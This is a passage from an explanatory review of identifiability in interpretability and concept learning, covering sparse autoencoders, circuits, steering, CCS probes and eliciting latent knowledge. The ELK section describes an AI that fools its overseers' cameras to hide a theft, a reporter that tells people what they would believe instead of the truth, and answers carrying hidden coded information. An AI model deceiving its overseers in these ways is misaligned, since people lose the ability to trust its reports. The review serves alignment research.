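Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature. The function σ sets negative entries to zero, S(z) penalises active features (often by summing their strengths), and λ sets the size of the penalty. The popular TopK version drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

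The sparsest accurate description may use combinations of the network's real concepts instead of the individual concepts researchers hope to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square. If the dictionary instead has nine features, one for each pairing, a single active feature is enough. Training for sparsity can therefore lead an autoencoder with enough features to learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

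A second problem is that dictionaries contain more directions than the activations have dimensions, so the same activations can be described in more than one way. Suppose the ward network's dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) for pain and (1, 2) for fatigue. The patient with activations (5, 4) is then both 5 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) and 2 × (2, 1) + 1 × (1, 2). Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so the training objective of a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 doesn't favor either.

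With every direction scaled to length 1, the strengths add up to 9 in the first description and about 6.7 in the second, so penalizing this sum would favor pain and fatigue. The penalty works less well for a patient with activations (5, 1), whose pain is 3 and whose fatigue is 1 below average. Strengths can't be negative, and the exact description with the smallest sum is 1 × (2, 1) + 3 × (1, 0). The "pain" feature therefore shows 1 unit of pain instead of 3.

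*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses the same kind of dictionary in an impossibility theorem. For some dictionaries, given any encoder that uses at most k features, another encoder is equally accurate but sometimes activates different features. Two training runs could therefore learn the same dictionary but assign different features to the same input.

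The meaning of a feature is a separate difficulty. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, assume that discrete concepts generate text and that a passage almost determines its concepts. They also assume that the token vectors are varied enough and that no single next token says too much about the concepts. Under these conditions, a language model's final representation is approximately

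f(x) ≈ A × [log p(concept value | x), for every value of every concept] + constant.

Recovering the individual terms requires undoing the matrix A. Many different decompositions can do this, especially if there are more concepts than dimensions, so Liu and colleagues add a sparsity assumption. They apply it to the probabilities rather than their logarithms because a log-probability of zero means that a concept is certainly present. Even a perfect decomposition would recover only the probability of pain given the text, not the patient's actual pain.

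### Two runs, two sets of features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the dictionary depends on chance. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

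An algorithm then paired the features of the two runs to maximize the average similarity between paired directions. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when they compared encoder weights as when they compared decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this standard, the runs shared 42% of their features. The 0.7 cut-off is arbitrary, but its exact value probably matters little because the similarities fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor ones.

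With nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run still appeared in no other. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Overlap fell as the dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for autoencoders that penalise the sum of feature strengths. Earlier studies of small autoencoders of this type on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features recurred. The amount of disagreement therefore seems to depend on the autoencoder's size, type and training.

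Many of the features that did not recur were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automatically written description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active, yet the closest match in the other run was almost unrelated. A convincing description therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same feature. Joshi and colleagues add that such scores can be high even for random structure.

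*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one would reappear in a new run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features mattered less and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but they were concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that recurred from run to run. This resembles blockwise identifiability. If pain and fatigue were in such a subspace, every run might recover the plane that contains them but different directions inside it.

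Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and checked the reconstruction error. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, so it had missed some information. Features similar to existing ones tended to increase the error, because the combined autoencoder then counted the same information twice. Leask and colleagues could swap these in only by removing their counterparts from the smaller dictionary.

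Some of the swapped features were narrower versions of a single older one. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a feature for base64 text split into three, one of them for digits. Other swapped features resembled several older ones, as a feature for "blue square" would resemble features for "blue" and "square". To test whether large dictionaries contain such composites, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary directions of the first. The second autoencoder broke a feature for "Einstein" into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

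A hospital designer would face the same choice of scale. A small dictionary might have one feature for pain, and a larger one might have separate features for headaches, knee pain and pain after surgery, or for pain in elderly patients. A machine told to lower the headache feature would do nothing about the other kinds of pain. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, but the designer can do this only if they already have a way to tell whether a feature suits the task.

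### Making the features repeatable

Song, Muhamed and colleagues responded in a 2025 position paper by arguing that interpretability research should prioritise features that recur across training runs. According to Nelson and colleagues, Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders to be stable, as measured by the similarity of their dictionaries. This is hard to reconcile with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, although Nelson and colleagues say the stability holds only in some settings. They also object to the measure, because their impossibility theorem shows that similar dictionaries do not guarantee similar codes.

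They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, independent runs agree closely on both the dictionary and the codes, up to the order and sign of the features. They prove that this holds under three main conditions:

1. Both autoencoders reconstruct the activations almost perfectly.
2. The directions active for either of two random inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another.
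3. Features occur in varied combinations and strengths. For example, no two features always appear together.

They later checked the argument in Lean, found that their original condition on the variety of strengths was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one.

The second condition excludes the dictionary with four directions in a plane. It also fails for pain and fatigue on their own, because their directions are far from perpendicular. Nobody can check the condition for every possible combination of features in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues check and encourage it only for combinations that occur in the data.

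They then changed the TopK design. They first allowed negative strengths, so that one feature can represent both more and less of something, then added a penalty for overlapping directions, and finally replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its answer in five steps. On artificial data with 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions, these changes almost eliminated the disagreement between runs. The overlap between two runs' active features (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either) rose from 0.11 to 0.997.

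The results on Pythia-160M were less clear:

| Version | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active features | Difference in strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Also penalising overlapping directions | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Also using the five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

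Allowing negative strengths helped most, and the version with the lowest reconstruction error had the least overlap. Better reconstruction therefore does not predict stability on real activations, despite its role in the theorem. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, though their autoencoders may also have been too small.

Perfect agreement between runs would not show that the features are the right ones. If every run learned features such as "blue square", the dictionary would be stable, but a designer who wanted to point at "blue" would have to combine three of them.

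*Complete or Sparse* examines when the activations would contain the right concepts in a form that sparsity can recover. It assumes that the network is trained on labels whose log-odds are weighted sums of the true latent variables. Let n′ be the number of independent weighted sums that the labels depend on. If the last layer has at least n′ neurons, then in every best solution the part of the representation that affects the predictions is Az, where z is the list of true latent variables and A is a matrix. With fewer neurons, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In an experiment with n′ = 8, a nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one when the layer had fewer than eight neurons, and both were almost perfect with eight or more.

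Even if A compresses many latent variables into fewer neurons, sparsity can make z recoverable. This works if at most k latent variables are active at once and every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent. Suppose the ward network also represents anxiety, which makes patients complain more and stay in bed less, along the direction (1, −1). If each patient has only one of the three problems, the two activations determine which problem it is and how severe, because no two directions are parallel. If patients can have two, the activations (5, 4) could mean 2 units of pain and 1 of fatigue, or 3 of fatigue and 2 of anxiety.

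This explains how sparse autoencoders could succeed, but the conditions are demanding. The uniqueness argument assumes A is known, but an autoencoder has to learn it. The argument also requires real concepts to be sparse. Sparsity is plausible for the concept of Einstein, who is absent from most texts, but less plausible for wellbeing, which everyone has to some degree.

### Circuits and algorithms

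Other researchers look for the steps of a network's computation instead of single features. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether only one account of those steps meets the usual standards for an explanation. It used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

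They tried two strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when the rest is removed, and then interpret each neuron in it as a logic gate. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that implement its steps. To test a match, the researcher runs the network on one input and overwrites the neurons for one step with their values from another input. If the match is correct, the output should change exactly as the algorithm predicts.

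| Question | Answers found in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network does the work? | 85 circuits, all perfectly accurate |
| What does a given circuit compute at each step? | 536 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the two algorithms tested |
| Where in the network are the algorithm's steps? | 159 perfect matches across the two algorithms |

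Some of these circuits presumably differ only by a connection that has no effect, so the first count may overstate the disagreement. Such connections don't explain why two different algorithms passed the same test.

Méloux and colleagues then varied the size of the networks and trained them on a range of logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had only one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had only one match with an algorithm. Training a network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for large models, which must use the same neurons for many tasks. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers still contained 3,209 valid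 circuits. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, so these counts don't show how severe the problem is there.

The choice of what may count as "the neurons for a step" matters a great deal. Méloux and colleagues assigned each step to a set of neurons. The general idea, known as causal abstraction, allows any map between activations and an algorithm's variables. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, the test becomes almost empty, as two algorithms for XOR show:

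- One computes P ("at least one input is on") and Q ("both are on"), and its output is on if P is true and Q is false.
- The other computes R ("only the first is on") and S ("only the second is on"), and its output is on if either is true.

No ordinary input makes P false and Q true, but overwriting P can, and the first algorithm then predicts "off". An unrestricted map can assign this combination to any unused pattern of activations from which the network happens to output "off". For the second algorithm, overwriting can make R and S both true, and the map can assign that combination to any unused pattern that leads to "on". Because activations are continuous, there are plenty of unused patterns for every new combination. Both algorithms can therefore pass at the same layer of the same network.

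Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). Under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match a network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. With such maps, a perfect score on the overwriting test provides no evidence about how the network works, because the map itself can perform the algorithm's computation.

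Restricting the map to linear functions removes most of this freedom. A linear map's values on a few independent patterns of activations determine its values on all their combinations, so a researcher can't choose a convenient value for each new case. But the restriction is an assumption about how networks store concepts. If a network stored pain in the form pain + fatigue², as in the earlier autoencoder example, a linear map could miss it. There is no obvious point at which a map becomes too complicated, so researchers who claim that a network computes pain have to specify which maps they allowed.

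### What steering shows

Steering means adding a vector to a network's activations to change its behaviour. Joshi and colleagues argue that a vector that reliably makes a language model refuse requests is a way to control refusal, but not necessarily the model's concept of refusal. The vector may mix several concepts, and other vectors may have the same effect.

In the two-number layer, many vectors can pass the same test. Suppose a researcher tests whether adding a vector raises the network's estimate of pain, (2a₁ − a₂)/3, by one unit. The vectors (2, 1), (1.5, 0) and (0, −3) all pass, as does every other vector on the line through them. But (2, 1) leaves fatigue unchanged, while (1.5, 0) lowers it by half a unit and (0, −3) lowers it by two units. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the vectors that change one weighted sum by a given amount form a 767-dimensional set.

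Measuring other concepts at the same time would expose the difference. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using about 380,000 artificial sentences that varied in four known ways: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

The features looked well separated by the usual correlational measures. Most were informative about only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the features. The main flaw was that each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might affect its own concept too little but would not affect the others.

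Steering a feature often changed several concepts instead of just the intended one. For each concept, the researchers steered the feature most correlated with it and used probes on the final layer to measure the changes. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in the others. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.31 for standard autoencoders, between 0.45 and 0.84 for TopK, and between 0.29 and 0.50 for sparse shift autoencoders, though a few features scored much higher than average. Because the denominator adds up several side effects, a score below 1 doesn't mean that any single side effect was as large as the intended change.

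When Mueller and colleagues steered two of the features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Effects can add up this way even when selectivity is poor. In the two-number layer, for example, the effects of adding (1.5, 0) and then (0, −3) add up perfectly, even though each vector changes both pain and fatigue. So showing that a feature doesn't interfere with others doesn't show that it controls only one concept.

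Part of the result may reflect the steering method, which set each feature to five times its highest value in the training data. This could push the network outside its normal range. The features that best detect a concept in the input may also differ from the ones that control it in the output. If so, correlation is a poor way to choose a steering feature, but a selective feature may still exist.

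Researchers do not always distinguish these kinds of evidence in their wording. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers about the internals of models. They used a three-level scale to compare the level of evidence for each claim with the level its wording suggested. A probe that predicts pain from activations gives evidence of association. Steering or removing a component gives evidence about the effects of interventions. Claims that a component is necessary, or is the only one that performs a function, belong to the highest level because they concern what would have happened otherwise.

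The wording went beyond the evidence in 53.5% of the 185 scorable claims (confidence interval 44% to 63%). It exceeded the evidence by one level in 41% of claims and by two in 12%. This was most common in papers about circuits, where authors typically show that changing a component affects the output and then call that component "the circuit".

The percentage depends heavily on how the annotators read ordinary phrases. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations, with human oversight. When seven models, including Opus, repeated the task with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus found gaps in only 42%. The instructions were to ignore hedges such as "may encode" and to put the verb "encodes" on the highest level, but a checklist for researchers in the same paper puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest. Joshi and colleagues say that the audit measures how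 readers could interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong. The two-level gaps are the most worrying for someone choosing what to tie a goal to, since they include papers that say a model "represents" a concept when the evidence is only that a probe can predict it.

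## What human labels pin down and what they leave open

On the original ward, two patients whose pain is known are enough to find the right formula. Suppose pain is u × complaints + v × time in bed, with unknown weights u and v. A patient with 5 units of complaints and 4 of time in bed has 2 units of pain, and a patient with 2 units of complaints and 1 of time in bed has 1 unit. The equations 5u + 4v = 2 and 2u + v = 1 give u = 2/3 and v = −1/3, which is the correct pointer. If pain and fatigue are Gaussian, no number of unlabelled records is enough to determine this pointer. In a layer with 768 activations, finding a linear pointer takes about 768 patients whose pain is known, or more if the labels are noisy.

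There are no exact measurements of pain, however. A nurse can usually only pick out patients who seem to be in a lot of pain, or record a diagnosis.

### Selecting records by concept

Roughly selected data can be enough to identify a concept, even when the mixing function is unknown and nonlinear. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz et al., 2024) defines a concept as a weighted sum a·z of the numbers in a latent representation z. To collect a dataset for a concept, a person keeps the records in which the concept seems to have a certain value b. The person's estimate of a·z contains random error, so the dataset also includes some records with slightly different values.

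Their theorem says that n concepts are identifiable from n + 2 datasets, of which n + 1 are selected in this way and one is the unselected data. The main conditions are:

- The mixing function is differentiable and never sends two latent states to the same observation.
- The errors are Gaussian, with the same variance everywhere, and don't depend on the latent state.
- The weights of the n concepts are linearly independent.
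- For any two concepts, some dataset selects for the first and not for the second.
- The selections vary enough in which concepts they involve and which values they pick. With n + 1 selected datasets, values drawn at random almost always pass, provided that any n of the datasets involve linearly independent combinations of concepts.

Any two models that fit all the datasets then agree on each concept up to order, scale and a constant shift.

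The simplest case has one concept. Suppose a nurse selects one group of patients whose pain seems to be about 1 and another whose pain seems to be about 3, with an error variance of 1. As in the earlier comparisons between contexts, the stretching by the mixing function cancels:

log p(x | about 3) − log p(x | about 1) = [(pain − 1)² − (pain − 3)²]/2 + constant = 2 × pain + constant.

The squares cancel and pain itself remains. A designer who knows which group had more pain also knows the direction of the scale.

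This result requires less than most earlier ones. Pain and fatigue can depend on each other in any way, and the learner only has to recover the chosen concepts. If the world has 1,000 latent variables and a designer cares about five of them, seven datasets are enough, whereas the theorems about interventions would require about 1,000. The published version, *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, adds that people can select for things they can't manipulate, such as psychological traits. They could select for wellbeing, for example, by picking out patients who seem to be doing well.

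In simulations with two to four concepts and up to eight latent dimensions, the mean correlation coefficient was between 0.86 and 0.98. The team then used the theory to steer the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model towards true answers. This raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an existing steering method. The experiment assumed that the model represents truth linearly, so it provides little evidence about whether the theorem applies to language models.

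The condition on the errors is most likely to fail. If frightened patients look comfortable, the nurse's estimate is closer to pain − fear + error. The theorem then applies to pain − fear instead, and a learner would recover that quantity just as reliably.

### Comparing classes

Diagnoses are easier to collect than judgments about pain, and they give information about several concepts at once. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, show what a learner can infer by comparing labelled classes, without assuming a particular form for the mixing function or the latent distributions. They assume that concepts are independent within a class, as "wings" and "feathers" might be once we know an animal is a bird. The learner must also prefer the model with the fewest connections between classes and concepts.

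Suppose anaemia affects only fatigue, while arthritis affects both pain and fatigue. Only arthritis affects pain, so the pairwise theorem guarantees that the learned variable for pain doesn't depend on fatigue. The learned variable for fatigue could still depend on pain, because neither diagnosis affects pain without fatigue.

Adding a third diagnosis, a fracture that causes pain but no fatigue, fixes this. In general, all class-dependent concepts are componentwise identifiable if, for each one, there is a group of classes in which exactly one class involves it and the others together involve every other class-dependent concept. Anything that doesn't vary with the class, such as the lighting in a set of photographs, is recovered only as a block.

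The learner can also recover which classes involve which concepts. This helps a designer name the variables. To find pain, for example, the designer can look for the variable that changes with arthritis and fractures but not with anaemia. If restricted movement follows the same pattern as pain, the condition fails and the learner may mix the two. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that all bark and are all furry.

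In simulations, recovery was better when the data met the condition than when they didn't. On photographs of clothes, the method found variables that changed the sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width of a pullover. These look like sensible concepts, but there was no list of the true ones to compare them with. The assumption of independence within a class is more worrying on a hospital ward, because pain keeps patients with arthritis awake, which makes pain and sleep dependent within that class.

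### Labels on a conclusion

Many labels describe a conclusion that depends on several concepts. Suppose a hospital refers patients to a specialist if they have pain or fatigue, but not both. A designer builds this rule into a model, so that a neural network predicts whether each problem is present and the rule computes the referral. Training adjusts the network until the computed referrals match those in the hospital's records.

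A network that reverses both judgments also gets every referral right. It reports pain and no fatigue for a patient with fatigue and no pain, and the patient qualifies for referral either way. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) uses the same kind of rule, where the label depends on whether the sum of two numbers is odd, and treats the problem as a failure of identifiability.

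The general name for this is a reasoning shortcut. Write β(c) for the conclusion that the rule draws from the concepts c. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) defines a shortcut through a relabelling α of the concepts that leaves every conclusion unchanged:

β(α(c)) = β(c).

Under the referral rule, two of the four combinations of pain and fatigue lead to a referral and two don't. A relabelling fits if it maps each combination to one with the same conclusion. Each combination has two such options, so 2⁴ = 16 relabellings fit, and only one is correct. If the network has to judge pain and fatigue separately, each from evidence about that problem alone, only the correct relabelling and the one that reverses both remain.

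An "or" rule pins down less. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. Three of the four combinations require stopping, and the model can read each of them as any of the three, so 3³ = 27 relabellings fit perfect driving data. One of them reports a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. This does no harm until someone adds a rule that the car may proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency, the car then mistakes a pedestrian for a red light and drives on.

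Accuracy on the original task can't reveal the mistake. Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four things: the rule, the combinations that occur in the training data, the functions the network can learn and the training loss. Each suggests a remedy. Designers can add a second task that uses the same concepts, restrict the network, or add a term to the loss, such as one that makes the network reconstruct its input. Labelling the concepts directly is the most straightforward remedy but also the most expensive, and finding an equally effective one that needs few annotations is an open problem.

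A few well-chosen labels may remove much of the ambiguity. When each problem has its own evidence, one patient whom the nurse has labelled as being in pain excludes the reversed network. With the 16 unrestricted relabellings, each labelled combination halves the number left, so it takes four to leave only one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves that the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically in favourable cases, but that in the worst case every ambiguous position may need a label. It also gives an algorithm that checks whether a set of rules admits shortcuts and another that adds constraints until no shortcuts remain. Both can be slow on large problems, since deciding whether a rule is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard.

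*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the amount of labelling needed by comparing inputs with a few labelled prototypes of each concept. It reports much better concepts on several benchmarks, including a driving task. Its theoretical argument requires examples of the same concept to form clusters in the network's representation. This clustering is plausible for red lights but less so for pain.

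Another approach is to keep the ambiguity and make it visible in the model's probabilities. If the records show only that a patient was referred, the model should give equal probability to "pain only" and "fatigue only". Many models can't do this because they treat the concepts as independent given the input. If such a model gives pain and fatigue a probability of 50% each, it predicts a referral only half the time. To predict a referral with certainty, it has to be certain about both concepts, even though it has no evidence for choosing "pain only" over "fatigue only" or the reverse. Ensembles and models that represent the concepts jointly avoid this problem. They still don't identify which learned concept is pain, but their uncertainty shows a designer that the labels leave this open.

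### Consistency in place of labels

Researchers have also tried to do without labels by using the logical properties of truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It takes a yes-or-no question and makes two texts from it, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". A linear probe reads a language model's activations on each text and outputs a probability p that the text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

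[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 50% to everything. Before training, the method averages the activations of the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe doesn't simply detect the last word.

On ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and adjusting for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. When misleading examples in the prompt cut one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, CCS still got 83.8%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one.

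The results suggested that truth might be one of very few features in a model with this kind of consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single it out. Let h be any feature of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether a nurse wrote the note on a weekday. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

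The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. Any feature that flips within each pair therefore gets a perfect score. For 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the answers, and all of them get this score. A linear probe can't express most of these assignments, so the one it finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Using activations from the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, they found that unsupervised probes no longer did better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes detected which word had been added, with perfect accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of each review, and the probes predicted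 Alice's opinion. The team noted that the probes might only have detected whether the last word matched her stated opinion, so this result doesn't prove that they had found a representation of her beliefs.

"Banana" can matter even though it appears in both texts of a pair, because its effect may not cancel. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that such a feature can change how the model represents the difference between the two answers. It proposes grouping similar pairs and subtracting each group's averages, which removes some of these distractions.

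Later methods use stronger forms of consistency. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) searches for a set of labels that is coherent under a model. The score is a constant times the sum of each label's log probability given all the other labelled examples, minus the number of logical contradictions. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct labels for judging common misconceptions and school mathematics. At guessing an author's gender from a blog post, the method reached 80% accuracy, while human annotators reached 60%.

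These results are much better than CCS's, but the method still finds whichever concept is most natural to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by defining good poems as those that mention the sun. Nothing in the model's understanding of poetry suggests that definition, and the method did no better than chance.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods on harder data, including probes trained on easy labelled questions in the hope that they would carry over to hard ones. On mathematics problems where a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that the methods pick out the most prominent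 feature. On whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Combining several probes, or combining the two kinds of training, helped in some cases but not others.

Canavan and colleagues also trained probes to recognise malicious computer commands using sets in which at least 99% of the commands were safe. Only the probe trained on easy labelled questions did well, and only with the larger of two models. A designer with labels for the hard cases could detect these failures but wouldn't need an unsupervised method.

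In hospital notes, a nurse's belief about a patient's pain is probably a more prominent feature than the pain itself. It is also just as consistent, because a nurse who believes a patient is in pain doesn't also believe the patient is free of it. The nurse's belief therefore meets every condition that CCS uses to identify the truth.

### Labels from people who can be fooled

If the labels also come from the nurse's opinion, labelling more patients doesn't help. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's defences. Its predictor works out what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks actions that lead to pictures people like. Some of these actions let a thief take the diamond and put a screen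 with a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor has to represent the theft in some way to predict the picture correctly.

The designers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal variables. They label cases in which people can be sure whether the diamond is there. Two kinds of reporter fit these labels:

- A direct translator finds the variables that represent the diamond and reports whether it is there.
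- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

They differ only when a person would be fooled, and no such case is in the training data with a correct label. In terms of probability, the labels multiply the odds between the two reporters by

P(labels | direct translator) / P(labels | human simulator) = 1.

This remains true after a million labels. Wrong labels make matters worse by favouring the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose we expect each reporter to match a label 99% of the time. Every time a labeller is fooled, the simulator matches the label and the translator doesn't, so the odds shift by a factor of 99 in the simulator's favour. Two such mistakes outweigh initial odds of 9,000 to 1 for the translator.

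Labels from someone who knows more than the observers would separate a reporter that describes what happened from one that simulates what an observer would believe. For example, a hospital patient might admit after going home that the pain was terrible. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a very careful observer who checks for every trick a human could invent. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics no human understands.

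AI assistants could teach people that physics, which would extend the labels further. But training a network on data may require far fewer resources than explaining the same knowledge to people, so human understanding could fall behind again. People could instead adopt the best predictive model that a search can find, but that model might contain no variable for "diamond", and its users would then face the original pointers problem.

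Since the labels fit more than one reporter equally well, the remaining option is to make an assumption about the reporter that singles one out. Christiano and colleagues proposed several such assumptions and looked for a counterexample to each. In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* added more, drawn from 197 proposals by outside researchers. The table gives the main ones.

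| Prefer reporters that… | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| are simple | A simulator has to contain a whole human world model | Translating from a huge predictor can be more complicated than simulating a person |
| are fast | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may be quick on the cases in the training data |
| use only early steps of the prediction | The theft happens before any clue to it reaches the camera | A predictor may know that people will be fooled before it knows whether the theft succeeds |
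| work with only one predictor | A simulator needs only the predicted video, so it works with many | A simulator can check which predictor it is attached to and give nonsense answers for any other |
| are consistent across similar cases | A simulator reports tampering only where people can see it | A simulator can pass the checks that people know how to make |
| change their answers gradually | A simulator's answer flips once tampering becomes too quick to see | A predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" reverses the meaning |
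| give answers useful to another AI | True answers reveal more about the predictor's state | A reporter can hide coded information in answers that nobody can check |

The counterexamples are not equally strong. Favoring simplicity fails as soon as the predictor is large and very different from a human world model, which is the case of most concern. Favoring speed holds up better, because a simulator that has to solve hard inference problems could take more computation than a translator that looks the answer up. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a training set that exploits this difference. They also left open whether some consistency check would make honest answers the strategy that takes the least computation. At the time, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

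Another proposal uses cases where the reporters would give different answers, without needing labels for them. If the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in another, but the videos are identical, a simulator gives the same answer both times. Designers could therefore reward a reporter whose answers depend on more than the video. But a simulator could also earn this reward by adding noise. When a person would be unsure, it could use irrelevant details of the predictor's state to choose among the answers the person would consider possible.

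These counterexamples show what training could produce, not what it usually produces. The direct translator may often be the easier function to learn, particularly when a network represents pain in a simple way and its task doesn't require modeling the nurse. The experiments with Alice's opinion suggest that language models represent something close to other people's beliefs, and that a probe can find this instead of the truth, but those probes were trained without labels.

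*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on feedback from evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each one is. In use, the model is told to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. On the ward, it might learn from hurried nurses, careful nurses and specialists, then extrapolate to someone who is never wrong about pain. The trend from worse to better evaluators is useful information that ordinary labels lack. But if a frightened patient can fool the specialists too, the data fit two kinds of ideal evaluator equally well, one who knows how much pain the patient is in and one who is an extremely good specialist but can still be fooled.

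## How much identification a goal needs

Some of this ambiguity makes no difference to what a machine does. Designers who can't tell two models apart can still set a clear goal if both models would lead the machine to prefer the same outcomes. To check this, take every model in the equivalence class, apply the same instruction to each, and compare how they rank the possible outcomes. The goal is well defined if

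x ranks above y in model M ⟺ x ranks above y in model M′

for all outcomes x and y and all models M and M′ in the class.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use a precise version of this test. They study reward learning, in which a machine infers a reward function (a formula that scores what happens) from people's choices or demonstrations. Let f(R) be the data that the reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be what the designer wants to compute from R, such as the best way to act. The data are good enough for this purpose if

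f(R₁) = f(R₂) ⟹ g(R₁) = g(R₂).

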